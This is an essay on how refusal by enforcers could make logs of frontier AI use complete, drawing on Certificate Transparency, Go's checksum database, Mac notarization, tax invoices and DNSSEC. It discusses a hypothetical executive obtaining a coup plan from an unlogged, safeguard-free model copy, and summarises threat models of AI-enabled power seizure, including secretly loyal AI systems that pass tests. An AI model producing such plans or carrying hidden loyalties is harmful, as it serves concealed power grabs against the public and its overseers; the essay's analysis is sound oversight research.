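# Who could refuse unlogged use of frontier AI models?

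## Why does a log of AI use need someone who refuses?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models keep records of how people use them, mainly to bill customers, trace faults and catch abuse. Some researchers also want outsiders to be able to use such records to find out who used a powerful model, for what, and with how much computing power. But a log doesn't restrain people who can leave their own use out of it, and the people best placed to do that run the company or government office that controls the machines.

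Suppose the chief executive of an AI company has a version of its newest model without the training that makes the public version refuse harmful requests. He asks it for a plan to seize control of the government, including which officials to win over, which to discredit, and which military networks to break into. The company logs its employees' queries, but an engineer has set up a separate copy of the model for him that writes nothing to the log. The model answers, and the log remains intact and accurate but has no record of his request.

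Inference means running a trained model to produce an output. The executive's use was unlogged, meaning that the inference left no entry in the log that should cover it. The designers of the web faced a similar problem with website certificates, the files that confirm a site's identity. They overcame it because browsers reject certificates that come without proof of logging. No comparable check prevents the executive from getting an answer through unlogged use.

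### What a log can prove

Whoever administers the machine that holds an ordinary log can delete a line from it. A transparency log is an append-only record designed to let other people detect later deletions or alterations. The operator computes a short fingerprint of all the entries, which changes if any entry changes, and publishes it with a signature at regular intervals. Anyone who kept last week's fingerprint can demand a mathematical proof that this week's log still contains last week's entries, unchanged and in the same order, and an operator who has removed one cannot supply it. The scheme depends on people keeping old fingerprints and comparing them, since a dishonest operator could otherwise show different logs to different people.

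A receipt is a signed statement, issued by a log, that a given entry has been or will be recorded. Anyone with the log's public key can check the signature in a fraction of a second, without searching the log. The software that serves an AI model could request a receipt before it processes a query, or attach one to the output.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the computer's operator cannot read or change the code and data inside it. Remote attestation lets an outsider check remotely what software is running there. The processor signs a fingerprint of the loaded software with a key that its manufacturer vouches for, and the outsider compares that fingerprint with that of a published program. A company could use this to show that a particular machine runs software that logs every query it handles, provided that the outsider trusts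 the manufacturer and nobody has broken the hardware's protection.

People may mean any of three things when they call a log trustworthy. The first is that entries stay unaltered, which a transparency log ensures fairly well. The second is that entries are true, meaning that they record the right user, model and amount of computing. A TEE helps here because attested software writes the entry and no employee can edit it on the way. But a TEE can't verify the purpose that a user declares, so a plotter could enter "election research". The third is completeness, meaning that every use has an entry.

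Completeness is the hardest property to prove because the evidence has to come from outside the log. A proof based on fingerprints covers only entries that exist. If the serving software numbers its queries, a gap in the sequence will reveal a missing entry, but queries to the executive's separate copy are never numbered, so they leave no gap. Similarly, attestation can establish what one machine runs, but not how many other machines hold a copy of the model.

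*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI systems, lists tamper-proof logging among the safeguards that frontier model infrastructure requires, along with access controls and insider-threat programmes. Tamper-proof logging is a sound safeguard against someone who edits the record, but in the executive's case nobody edits anything, so even a perfectly tamper-proof log can contain no record of him.

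A complete log therefore needs an enforcer, a party that withholds something the user needs unless the log records the use. One kind of enforcer is a relying party, which decides whether to accept a credential. For example, a website's certificate has no effect in a browser unless the browser accepts it.

### Why insiders matter most

An ordinary customer reaches a model through the company's servers, and the company has its own reasons to record what he does. An insider, someone with privileged access such as an executive, employee or official, may be able to choose which server and software he uses and what they record. The fullest account of what he might do with that freedom is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

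Forethought starts from the point that even dictators rely on other people. They need soldiers to obey and civil servants to carry out orders, and any of these people may refuse or tell others what is happening. Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI could remove that check. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems that pass their tests but are secretly loyal to him and serve him later. And a few people could gain exclusive access to abilities that help in seizing power, such as weapons design, hacking, persuasion and political strategy.

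The argument about exclusive access is the most relevant to logging. As models grow more dangerous, companies will probably restrict who may use them, even among employees. Those limits may not bind the people at the top. Chief executives "could demand unrestricted access without monitoring", in Forethought's words, and could justify it by their own productivity or by the wish to reduce legal liability. Heads of state and military leaders could cite national security. Senior figures also influence how a project divides its computing power, so they could direct more of it to their own work. AI systems may also take over the research, which would remove the human researchers who need daily access to the strongest models and might notice something odd.

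A complete log would partly replace those missing witnesses. It would also be relevant to the other two dangers, because if an executive orders an AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next model, that order is a use of AI and the log would record it.

Nobody has staged such a coup, so all of this rests on argument and invented scenarios. Forethought also states that its risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of April 2025, when the report appeared. But the claim that matters for logging, that a chief executive can get himself exempted from his own company's monitoring, is much less speculative. It depends on corporate authority, so it would hold even for a model of modest ability.

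Forethought's proposed remedies rely on records. It wants AI projects to log internal use and review it afterwards, because some misuse shows only as a pattern over many sessions, and because lobbying or a search for software flaws can look innocent until a reviewer compares it with the user's official duties. Models without guardrails should be accessible only through interfaces that log and monitor use, or only with the permission of several people. In high-stakes settings such as the military and AI research, trusted outsiders should be told who uses AI systems, for what and with how much computing power, and the public should get redacted versions. If a developer keeps a powerful capability to itself, several trusted parties should at least receive the logs and transcripts. Forethought also wants security to hold against even the most senior insiders.

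The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on his way to power. It argues that some are hard to remove alone, because a government cannot unilaterally rewrite the terms on which it buys AI, and an executive who ends a transparency arrangement harms other powerful people, who may resist. That argument works when the removal is visible, but the executive with a separate copy of the model has not visibly removed any protection.

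### When does it pay to be logged?

A small calculation shows how much depends on refusal. Let V be the value to a user of having others accept what he presents to them, c the cost to him of being logged, and r the share of acceptors who refuse anything unlogged. If he logs, everyone accepts and he ends up with V − c. If he does not, only the remaining acceptors deal with him and he gets (1 − r) × V. Logging is the better choice when

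c < r × V

that is, when the cost of being logged is below the share who refuse times the value of acceptance.

Put V at 100. An honest user loses little by being logged, some confidentiality and a slight delay perhaps, so let his cost be 1. He complies once more than 1% of acceptors refuse unlogged use. A plotter for whom exposure would cost 80 complies only if more than 80% refuse. If nobody refuses, the right-hand side is zero and he never complies. (Neither does the honest user, unless something else moves him, so an absence from the log would not even look suspicious.)

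Between those thresholds, for example when 30% of acceptors refuse, all the honest users log their use but the plotter doesn't. The log's operator can then report that it covers nearly all use, even though it omits the use people wanted it to record. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that a log works against insiders.

If the plotter would lose 150 from exposure and gain only 100 from acceptance, no amount of refusal will make him log his use. Universal refusal would still deny him that acceptance. A strict enforcer is therefore useful whether the plotter logs and is seen or doesn't log and is shut out.

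The formula also assumes that each acceptor accounts for an equal share of the value, which overstates the enforcers' power. A website cannot choose its visitors' browsers, so it loses some visitors with each browser that refuses it. But someone who wants to run a model may need only one willing supplier of computing power. If 90 of 100 suppliers insist on a log but one of the other ten has enough capacity, he loses almost nothing from the refusals, and for him r is close to 0 rather than 0.9. V may also be tiny, because the executive can act on a plan he has read without showing anyone where it came from. This is one way AI output differs from a certificate.

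### Gatekeepers

Legal scholars have studied refusal as a method of enforcement for decades. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they could prevent but neither commit nor chiefly profit from. He called one form of this gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct "by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers". Accountants and lawyers are the standard examples. A fraudulent company needs an auditor's signature, so a law that holds auditors liable for frauds they let through can stop some frauds that the threat of prison does not.

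*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) reproduces Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty. The misconduct must be serious, and no practical penalty can deter it. Private parties must lack enough reason to police it on their own. The gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, regardless of what the wrongdoer wants or what alternatives the market offers. Legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the friction that gatekeeping causes for innocent third parties.

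Unlogged use of AI to prepare a coup meets the condition about penalties almost by definition. A punishment deters in proportion to the chance of being caught, and leaving no log entry lowers that chance. A plotter who succeeds may also escape punishment by controlling the courts that would have tried him.

Kraakman distinguished several roles, including the chaperone and the bouncer. A chaperone, such as a company's regular lawyer, knows the client well and makes complicated judgements about his conduct. A bouncer turns people away on some simple ground. Judging whether a conversation with an AI model forms part of a plot is a chaperone's work, and it is slow and easy to get wrong. Receipts let the enforcer act as a bouncer instead, since software can check whether a receipt is valid. The enforcer need not understand the use, because whoever reads the log afterwards makes the harder judgement.

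Kraakman's theory needs some adjustment to apply to logging. Kraakman wrote about gatekeepers whom the law makes liable, whereas an enforcer of logging may act voluntarily, as browser makers do. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from the misconduct they could prevent, but an AI company is much closer to the wrongdoer when its own chief executive is the suspect. Adjusted for these differences, Kraakman's conditions give four questions to ask anyone who might refuse unlogged use.

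1. Must the use pass through it? This comes from the clause about market alternatives. Zittrain describes how regulators could control much online conduct through the firms that carried, hosted or indexed it, until newer file-sharing programs worked without any central site to blame or shut down. A model on hardware that the user's own side controls removes the middleman in much the same way.

2. Can it tell logged from unlogged use at that moment? A receipt makes the check cheap, but only if it is firmly tied to the use in question and reaches the enforcer before the user has what he came for. An auditor who finds the gap a month later can raise the alarm. He can no longer refuse.

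3. Will it bear the cost of refusing? Refusal drives away customers and sometimes hits innocent ones. When the log breaks down, the enforcer must either fail closed, which means that service stops, or fail open, which means that it continues without a record. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists among the recognised flaws of the method that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they monitor, and that they may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. The law can make this worse. Zittrain recounts how a New York court in 1995 held the online service Prodigy to the strict standard of a publisher because it screened its users' messages, while CompuServe had earlier won its case as a supposedly passive conduit. Until Congress changed the rule, a service could lower its legal risk by looking less.

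4. Can the suspect overrule it? Kraakman required prevention regardless of what the wrongdoer prefers. A fraudulent client can dismiss his auditor, but he still needs another one to sign. An executive or a head of state may be able to give the enforcer orders.

The executive's own security team, however competent, fails on the first and last questions and probably on the third. It sees only the servers it knows about, so he could use a model without going through it. On those servers, it can tell at once whether a query produced a log entry. But its members would risk their jobs by cutting off their employer, and he can order an exemption anyway.

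Forethought's proposal that several people must approve access to an unguarded model would help somewhat, because the executive would have to persuade or dismiss several colleagues, each of whom would learn that he had asked. Forethought also suspects that many who might seize power are opportunists, who would act if they had the means but would not go to great lengths to get them. Even a removable barrier may be enough to stop them. But a determined executive could wait until AI systems have taken over his colleagues' jobs, when nobody inside the company would be left to refuse him.

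## How did Certificate Transparency become binding?

The executive's security team would have to refuse the man it works for. Browser makers are better placed to refuse, because a website must show its certificate to each visitor's browser before it can send a page securely, and the website's owner can't control the browser. They have used this position to enforce Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. Chrome introduced the first mild penalty for unlogged certificates in 2015, and Firefox began refusing them only in 2025.

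### The problem with certificate authorities

A certificate authority is an organisation that checks who controls a website and then signs a certificate for it. Browsers keep a list of the authorities they trust, and an authority on that list can usually vouch for any website, so one careless or dishonest authority endangers websites that have never dealt with it. In 2011 a widely trusted authority improperly issued a certificate for Google's domains, and attackers used it to intercept the traffic of Iranian internet users (Stark, Sleevi and colleagues, 2019, *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?*). Browser makers removed the authority from their lists only after the attack.

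Certificate Transparency, first standardised in 2013, lets website owners search public logs for certificates they never requested. Certificate authorities normally submit the entries themselves, although the logs are meant to expose their mistakes.

### From the authority to the browser

*Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (Ayer, 2025) describes what happens when, for example, a shop requests a certificate for its website. The certificate authority first prepares a precertificate, which contains the details of the certificate it intends to issue, and submits it to several logs. Each log returns a receipt called a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The authority copies the SCTs into the final certificate and gives it to the shop, which doesn't have to do anything further about logging.

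When a customer then enters the shop's address, his browser begins setting up an encrypted connection with the shop's server, which presents its certificate before sending any of the page. The browser checks that the certificate leads back to a trusted authority and has not expired. Chrome is built on the open-source code Chromium, which has two components for handling the SCTs, according to the project's documentation, Google's *Certificate Transparency*. The first checks each SCT's signature against a list of known logs and confirms that the SCT belongs to this certificate. The second checks whether the valid SCTs satisfy Chrome's policy on how many there must be and who must have issued them.

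If they don't, Chrome refuses the certificate and blocks the connection. The customer sees a full-page warning instead of the shop, with the error code ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED. If only an image or a script comes from a server with an unlogged certificate, the page loads without it.

The browser makes this decision without contacting any log. It relies on the SCT, the log operator's promise to add the certificate to the public record. One log's published settings, which Ayer reproduces, allow 24 hours for this, so a fraudulent certificate could be in use for a day before anyone could find it. An operator could also break the promise, and the SCT would still pass the browser's check.

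Chrome's policy makes such a deception harder by requiring SCTs from more than one log. In 2018 it required between two and five, with at least one from a log run by Google and one from a log run by somebody else. An attacker who wanted to hide a certificate had to get valid SCTs from several logs and then stop all of them from publishing it. Outsiders can also request proof that a log contains a particular certificate, and can compare the log's fingerprints over time. In February 2017 a log run by the company Venafi published two inconsistent versions of itself after an outage at Amazon's cloud service. An outside researcher's monitoring software detected the inconsistency, and Chrome disqualified the log. But in 2018 Stark and colleagues still described the tools for this kind of auditing as experimental and not widely deployed.

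An SCT also doesn't show that a certificate is legitimate. A log would presumably have accepted the fraudulent Google certificate of 2011, since a trusted authority had signed it. Google could then have found it by searching the log, but the entry would have protected nobody without such a search.

An SCT must match its certificate very strictly, because otherwise it could be used for a different certificate. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) reports 16 certificates from four authorities with invalid SCTs inside them. GlobalSign issued 12 of these, and its only error was listing the website's names and addresses in a different order in the final certificate than in the precertificate.

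### The deadlines

Google began by withdrawing a privilege, which it could do without breaking any website. Authorities make additional checks before issuing Extended Validation certificates, and Chrome on desktop computers used to display the owner's legal name beside the address of a website that had one. In September 2013 Google announced that Extended Validation certificates would lose this display if they were not logged, and the rule took effect in January 2015. Most authorities began adding SCTs to these certificates only in the month before the deadline. A few hardly reacted. Between January 2015 and July 2018 Certplus issued 1,391 Extended Validation certificates, none with an SCT inside, and Verizon's authority included SCTs in 6 out of 8,556. Their customers lost the name display, but visitors may not have noticed its absence, according to earlier research cited by Stark and colleagues.

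Chrome then began refusing unlogged certificates, but only from authorities that had misissued certificates. It required logging for all certificates that Symantec's authorities issued from 1 June 2016, and rejected those that did not comply. Symantec had let its customers strip full domain names from their log entries, an option meant for private internal sites. Some large public websites selected it by accident, and Chrome turned their visitors away. Logging failures made up 1.2% of all certificate errors in Chrome in the week ending 9 September 2016, soon after the rule reached ordinary users, and 0.3% five weeks later.

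In October 2016 Google announced that Chrome would require logging for every new publicly trusted certificate from October 2017, but it later postponed the requirement to April 2018. *Certificate Transparency in Chrome* (Sleevi, 2017) explained that the delay would let other browsers build their own support, give log operators time to strengthen their logs, and let businesses obtain controls for their own certificates. Scheitle and colleagues found that logging by certificate authorities stayed fairly limited after the first announcement, then rose steeply from March 2018, weeks before the new deadline. That month Let's Encrypt, one of the largest authorities, started to log more than two million precertificates a day.

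In February 2018, O'Brien (2018) told certificate authorities in *Certificate Transparency Enforcement in Google Chrome* that the final rule would apply to certificates issued after 30 April. Chrome began rejecting unlogged ones in late July, with version 68. Older certificates remained valid without SCTs, which spared millions of websites but left a loophole for an authority willing to backdate a new certificate. The loophole closed as certificates from before the cut-off expired.

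Apple announced that it would enforce logging for certificates issued after October 2018, and its devices now check SCTs against Apple's own list of logs. Firefox took much longer. Its maker, Mozilla, had experimental code by 2018 but had kept it switched off for over a year because it slowed the browser, and some developers doubted the benefit justified the work. *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (Keeler, 2025) announced that Firefox would require essentially two SCTs from version 135, released that February. The Android version followed with version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026). For six and a half years after Chrome began to refuse all new unlogged certificates, an attacker holding one could still use it against Firefox users.

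### What happened when Chrome refused

Most of what is known about the effects of enforcement comes from Stark and colleagues. Six of the eight authors worked at Google and one at Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites on their owners' behalf, so they were assessing a project their employers had promoted. But few others could have collected the data. They used statistics from Chrome, which then had over two billion installations, and error reports from users who had agreed to send them. They also drew on Google's web crawler records for three lists of websites, the contents of 36 logs, and 75 discussions in Chrome's help forum.

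In the week ending 1 February 2018, 63.2% of the encrypted connections that Chrome evaluated met its logging policy. Seven months later, after the general rule took effect, the policy was compulsory for 42.6% of connections, and 99.5% of those complied. But failures rose from 0.02% of certificate errors on main pages in February to 3.4% in early September. The ten websites that caused the most errors that week served no SCTs, and eight of them were government sites.

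Many visitors ignored the warning, so Chrome's refusal held only about half the time. In the week ending 2 September 2018, users clicked through 49.0% of the logging errors that Chrome displayed, compared with 28.2% of all certificate errors that Chrome lets people bypass. Websites can prevent this with a security setting that makes certificate errors impossible to bypass, but many do not use it.

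Other users switched browsers. In 19% of the forum discussions, people said that the blocked websites worked elsewhere or that they now used another browser to reach them. People who post in a help forum are not typical users, and many of these posts dated from autumn 2016, when a bug made outdated copies of Chrome reject websites whose certificates had been properly logged. Still, the posts show that the first browser to refuse unlogged certificates risks losing users, who can open the blocked websites in a competitor's browser.

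Chrome lets an organisation turn off the check on computers it manages, for chosen web addresses or certain authorities. Certificates from an organisation's own private authority have never needed SCTs, and public logs do not accept them. Google also describes how an organisation can ask a public authority to leave a certificate out of the logs and then set its own computers to accept it. These exemptions make sense for internal websites whose names a company wants to keep private. Certificate Transparency works because website owners do not administer the millions of browsers that enforce it. It therefore does not bind people who control both the website and the browser, which is close to the executive's position when he runs a model on his own company's machines.

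### Did only refusal produce adoption?

The timing of the certificate authorities' behaviour suggests that the threat of Chrome's penalties drove compliance. Twice, they ignored the logs until a deadline approached and then rushed to comply. But the penalties in force in February 2018 don't fully explain compliance that month. Only 15% of connections would have been blocked or lost the Extended Validation display for non-compliance, yet 63.2% complied. So at least 48% of connections met the policy even though Chrome would not have penalised them for failing to.

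Cloudflare accounts for much of the difference. It logged every certificate it served, although no browser required this for most of them. Among compliant websites in Alexa's list of the 10,000 most visited sites, 42.4% used certificates that Cloudflare had obtained for its customers. Symantec certificates accounted for 26.8%, Extended Validation certificates for 13.4%, and GlobalSign certificates for 10.3%. GlobalSign had begun adding SCTs to all its certificates in autumn 2017 because of Chrome's coming rule. These groups overlap, and Stark and colleagues inferred the likely reasons for compliance from the certificates without asking anyone. The proportions were different in a broader sample of nearly two million sites drawn from Chrome users' browsing, where Cloudflare's share of compliant sites was 26.6% and Symantec's was 37.7%.

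The claim that only refusal produced adoption is therefore false if adoption means the share of traffic with SCTs. It is much stronger if adoption means that an attacker can no longer leave his certificate out of the logs. Cloudflare had nothing to hide and could log its customers' certificates routinely, so its loss from being logged, in the earlier calculation, was tiny. Someone with a fraudulent certificate for Google's domains had a strong reason to keep it out of the logs. Voluntary logging by honest parties did not prevent this, and in early 2018 browsers would still have accepted the unlogged certificate from most authorities.

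Voluntary logging did make refusal practical, however. If Chrome had demanded SCTs when hardly anyone supplied them, it would have put warnings on most of the secure web, and people would have learned to click through them or switched to another browser. By July 2018, so many certificates carried SCTs that few users noticed Chrome's new requirement. Stark and colleagues doubt that the system would have spread widely without investment from large companies such as Google and Cloudflare, and the low error rate supports their view.

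### When a logged certificate is refused

Enforcement still sometimes penalizes websites that have concealed nothing. In December 2025 Ayer, whose company SSLMate monitors the logs, reported that within about a week 16 authorities had issued certificates that some or all of the main browsers rejected. He found them by searching his company's copy of the logs, so these certificates were on the public record. Most of the authorities had used the wrong logs.

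Each log takes only certificates that expire within a set period, typically six months long, so authorities have to move to new logs twice a year. Apple and Google each publish a list of the logs that their software recognises, and Firefox and Microsoft's Edge use Google's. An authority has to choose logs that both lists mark as usable. That winter, Google had set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one, so two of its new logs were not ready in time. Two new logs run by the authority DigiCert were missing from Apple's list for reasons that Ayer could not discover. Enough other logs were available, but the 16 authorities had not checked properly. Cybertrust Japan also left out part of the SCTs when it copied them into certificates, which invalidated the SCTs' signatures.

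Five of the authorities had fixed their systems by the time Ayer published. The other 11 had all issued more broken certificates in the previous two days, a week after his first public warning. Nobody fined them, and they didn't have to publish an incident report, because authorities are allowed to issue certificates without adequate SCTs. Those certificates don't work in browsers that enforce the policy. This makes enforcement automatic and hard to negotiate away, but it first hurts the website's owner, who may not know what an SCT is.

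Chrome, Firefox and Edge stop enforcing Certificate Transparency once a copy of the browser is 70 days out of date, because it may not recognise newer logs. Someone who never updates their browser therefore loses the protection without a warning.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

The authorities made their 2025 mistakes while collecting SCTs from other organisations' logs and copying them into certificates. A new design, Merkle Tree Certificates, would remove that step. Its main purpose is to protect websites against future quantum computers. Signatures that resist such computers are much larger than today's, and a certificate contains several signatures, one from the authority and one in each SCT.

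Under the new design, an authority adds each certificate to a tree, a structure that condenses many entries into one short fingerprint. The authority signs the fingerprint, so one signature can cover millions of certificates. The website then sends the browser a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) claims that this makes it impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree.

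The mathematics supports only part of that claim. It ensures that a valid certificate belongs to a tree the authority has signed, but the authority could in principle sign a tree and show it to nobody else. Google therefore plans to have Chrome also reject certificates without evidence that others hold a copy of the authority's log. According to *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* (Clements, 2026), a standalone certificate will need at least two signatures, one from the authority and one from a recognised mirror, which keeps such a copy. For a more compact type of certificate, Google's servers will check that mirrors hold the log before Chrome trusts the relevant part of the tree. This design makes logging part of issuance, but it still depends on a browser that rejects certificates without the right proof.

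None of this is in general use yet. Google and Cloudflare are testing the certificates on real traffic, each backed by a conventional certificate in case it fails. Google plans to admit operators of existing logs in the first quarter of 2027 and further authorities in the third. Cloudflare intends to run its own authority and issue the new certificates from early 2027, and has applied to four of the programmes through which software makers decide which authorities to trust (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Let's Encrypt is aiming for a test service in late 2026 and a working one in 2027 (Help Net Security, *Let's Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale*).

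### Why it worked

Certificate Transparency became binding partly because very few organisations had to change. Five certificate authorities issued 99% of the certificates that Scheitle and colleagues counted in the logs for April 2018. Once those five added SCTs, nearly every website with a new certificate complied without its owner doing anything. Stark and colleagues contrast this with an earlier security measure, public key pinning, which relied on each website's owner to specify the keys that browsers should accept for the site. Owners found it hard to set up correctly, few tried, and Chrome decided to abandon it.

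Browsers also already checked certificates and rejected bad ones, so Google added a condition to a check that websites could not avoid if they wanted secure connections with the public. Certificate authorities could not overrule the browser makers, because browser makers decide which authorities to trust.

The extra check adds little time. In September 2018, half of Chrome's SCT checks took no more than 1.1 milliseconds and 99% took less than 13.3, while validating the certificate itself took 88 milliseconds on average. Like Kraakman's bouncer, Chrome turns certificates away on a simple ground. Such a check can still be hard to build, as Firefox's years of trouble with its own code show.

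Finally, Google could tighten the rule gradually. It started with a display that few people noticed, then covered authorities with a poor record, and then every new certificate. Each stage exposed faults while they affected few users. For the first stage, Google also made a list of older Extended Validation certificates that were in the logs but carried no SCTs. The list initially preserved the display on more than 70% of connections that used such certificates. When a log failed, Google also had milder options than complete distrust. It could freeze the log, so that existing SCTs stayed valid but new ones did not count, or disqualify it while still accepting certificates that had enough SCTs from other logs. These options mattered because websites relied heavily on a few logs. In February 2018, disqualifying just two, one run by Google and one by Symantec, would have invalidated the certificates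 of 458 websites in the Alexa top 10,000, or 12% of those that complied.

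## Where else has signing or logging depended on someone refusing?

Browsers enforce the rules for web certificates. Other signing and logging systems have relied on different enforcers, and some have never had one. The Go programming language, Apple's Macs and several countries' tax authorities refuse unsigned or unlogged items by default. Some internet domain names and software packages have carried signatures for years, but almost nobody refuses the ones without them.

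### Refusal by default

Go programmers build much of their software from modules, pieces of code that other people publish. A module's author could change the code behind a version number after others have started relying on it, and the server that delivers the module could give one victim a different copy. Go's designers proposed to expose such changes with a checksum database, a transparency log that lists a hash (a short fingerprint) of each publicly available version.

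The go command, which downloads modules and builds programs, looks up the hash in the log the first time a project uses a module. If the downloaded code doesn't match, the command reports the mismatch and exits, according to the documentation in *GOSUMDB Environment*. Otherwise, it saves the hash in a file in the project and doesn't check the log for that version again.

Users of Go 1.12 and earlier had to run a separate program to check their modules against the log, The Go Blog explained at the launch. Later versions check automatically. By 15 February 2026 the log held 50,138,204 entries, according to Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, which checks the log for inconsistencies. Module authors don't have to submit anything, so the number of entries doesn't show how many chose to comply. An honest author may never notice the system, and refusals mostly affect code that someone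 has altered.

The check shows only that everyone gets the same code, so a module that was malicious from the start still gets an entry. A programmer can also change one setting to point the go command at a different database, so the check constrains the people who supply the code but not the person who runs the command.

A developer who wants a Mac program notarized uploads it to Apple, whose automated service scans it for malware and issues a cryptographic stamp. Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks software from outside Apple's store, then looks for that stamp.

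Like Google, Apple tightened its rule in stages. In 2018 it said that a future version of macOS would require notarization. It then applied the rule to developers registering for a signing certificate for the first time, and in 2019 extended it to everyone who distributed software with such a certificate (MDJ, *Finally, Notarization*, 2020). In *Notarizing Your Mac Software for macOS Catalina*, Apple relaxed the technical conditions until January 2020 so that developers could submit programs built with older tools. Strict enforcement began on 3 February 2020, and MacRumors (2019) reported that software notarized before then would continue to run.

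A developer who doesn't comply can still reach determined users. As Engadget's *Apple will start enforcing its Mac app security policy in February* (2019) put it, they can run the program if they are "willing to jump through a few hoops". The hoops are a warning and a trip to the system settings, according to ZKM's *OS Deprecation*, a record of lost software kept by a German media-art centre. Compliance requires a developer account at $99 a year. Programs whose developers have given up their accounts can't get the stamp, so macOS blocks them by default even if they are harmless. There seems to be no public count of how many developers notarized their software before they had to, so the case is better evidence of how to introduce a refusal than of how much it changes. (Apple has since applied a stricter refusal to its own servers in Private Cloud Compute, where its devices won't send data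 to a server running unlogged software.)

Tax authorities can use buyers' self-interest to get sales recorded. Under a value added tax, a business hands over the tax it collected from customers minus the tax it paid to suppliers, but it needs invoices to claim that deduction. In countries including Mexico and Brazil, an electronic invoice becomes valid only when the tax authority, or a firm it has licensed, authorises it. The authority therefore has a record of the sale before the buyer can use the invoice.

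A restaurant that buys an oven for 1,000 plus 160 in value added tax, and collects 400 in tax from its customers, owes 240 with a valid invoice and 400 without one. The owner therefore has a good reason to refuse an oven that comes without an invoice, whatever he thinks of tax evasion. The seller could offer him a discount of 160 to make up the difference, but that would use up all the tax the seller hoped to keep. The owner loses this incentive if he also hides the restaurant's sales, because he then has no use for the deduction. Diners don't have the incentive either, because they can't deduct anything.

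### Paying shoppers to ask for receipts

The economist Joana Naritomi, in *Incentivizing consumers against tax evasion*, calls the missing incentive at the final sale a "last mile problem". The Brazilian state of São Paulo tried to solve it with Nota Fiscal Paulista, a programme that gave shoppers tax rebates and lottery tickets for collecting receipts. Shoppers could also check whether a shop had reported their purchase, and complain if it hadn't.

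In *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, Naritomi (2019) measured the programme's effect by comparing the sales reported by retailers with those reported by wholesalers, who rarely sell to ordinary shoppers. She found that the programme raised reported sales by at least 21% over four years. Tax revenue grew less, partly because firms also reported more expenses, but it still rose by 9.3% after the state paid for the rewards.

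This is surprising, because the reward was smaller than the tax, so shop and shopper could both have gained by cheating. If the tax on a purchase was 10 and the reward was worth 2, for example, a shop could offer a discount of 5 to anyone who went without a receipt. Naritomi's results fit several explanations for why such deals didn't make the programme fail. Concealing them has fixed costs, and a customer who has been offered one may report the shop. In the 2018 working paper, Naritomi found that firms issued 7% more receipts and reported 3% more revenue after their first complaint. Lotteries may also have helped, since people tend to overvalue a small chance of a large prize, and the shop would have to offer a larger discount to compete.

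The study is a limited guide to other enforcers. Its main estimate assumes that retailers' and wholesalers' reported sales would have moved together without the programme. São Paulo introduced the rebates, lotteries and complaints together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The study also measures reported sales, which can rise a good deal while some shops still hide the sales they most want to hide. But it shows that a government can create enforcers by paying people who otherwise had no reason to ask for a record.

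### Signatures without refusal

The domain name system (DNS) translates a website's name into the numerical address of a server. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers so that a forger can't change them unnoticed. Any checking is usually done by a resolver, a server that looks up names for users and often belongs to their internet provider. A resolver that checks signatures, called a validating resolver, withholds any answer whose signature is wrong.

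To find out how many users have this protection, the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC places online advertisements containing a small script that makes the user's browser look up a name APNIC has deliberately signed wrongly. APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) explains that if the lookup fails, all of the user's resolvers must be validating, because any resolver that didn't validate would have supplied the answer. A user is therefore unprotected if even one of their resolvers doesn't validate.

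In 2025 the DNSSEC validation rate reached 36%, but only 7% of domains had the signed link to the level above that a resolver needs to validate them. CircleID reports both figures from a February 2026 post by Jantzen and Thomassen on APNIC's blog. Whisper Security's *State of DNSSEC* found signatures on only 4.7% of 209 million domains, and on 12.6% of the popular websites it covered. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) gives provisional figures from Cloudflare's public resolver for September 2026. About 10% of queries were for signed domains, but Cloudflare counted only 0.54% as validated end to end, because few of the computers that send it queries ask for the signatures.

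The 36% validation rate overstates how much refusal there is, because a validating resolver rejects only bad signatures. If a domain's owner has never set up DNSSEC, the resolver delivers the unsigned answer as usual. The share of acceptors who refuse, r in the earlier calculation, is therefore close to zero for unsigned domains. An owner who signs takes on a new risk, because a mistake can make the website unreachable for the roughly one-third of users whose resolvers validate.

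Internet providers don't have much reason to insist either. APNIC (2025) reports that some have validated for more than a decade and others are still starting, while a few, including Altibox in Norway and Telkom in South Africa, have been turning validation off. Some providers are understandably unsure why they should validate, since customers will blame them when a badly signed website fails to load and will probably never hear of a forgery they stopped. Signing is still growing, however. Osterweil (2026) reports that the number of records linking signed domains to the level above them rose by 795,410 between October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

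Software packages have a similar problem. Programmers publish this reusable code in public registries such as npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can upload a malicious version under a trusted name. Provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source code and automated build produced a package, make this easier to detect. Sigstore, a free signing service, issues a short-lived certificate to the build, so the maintainer has no long-term signing key to protect.

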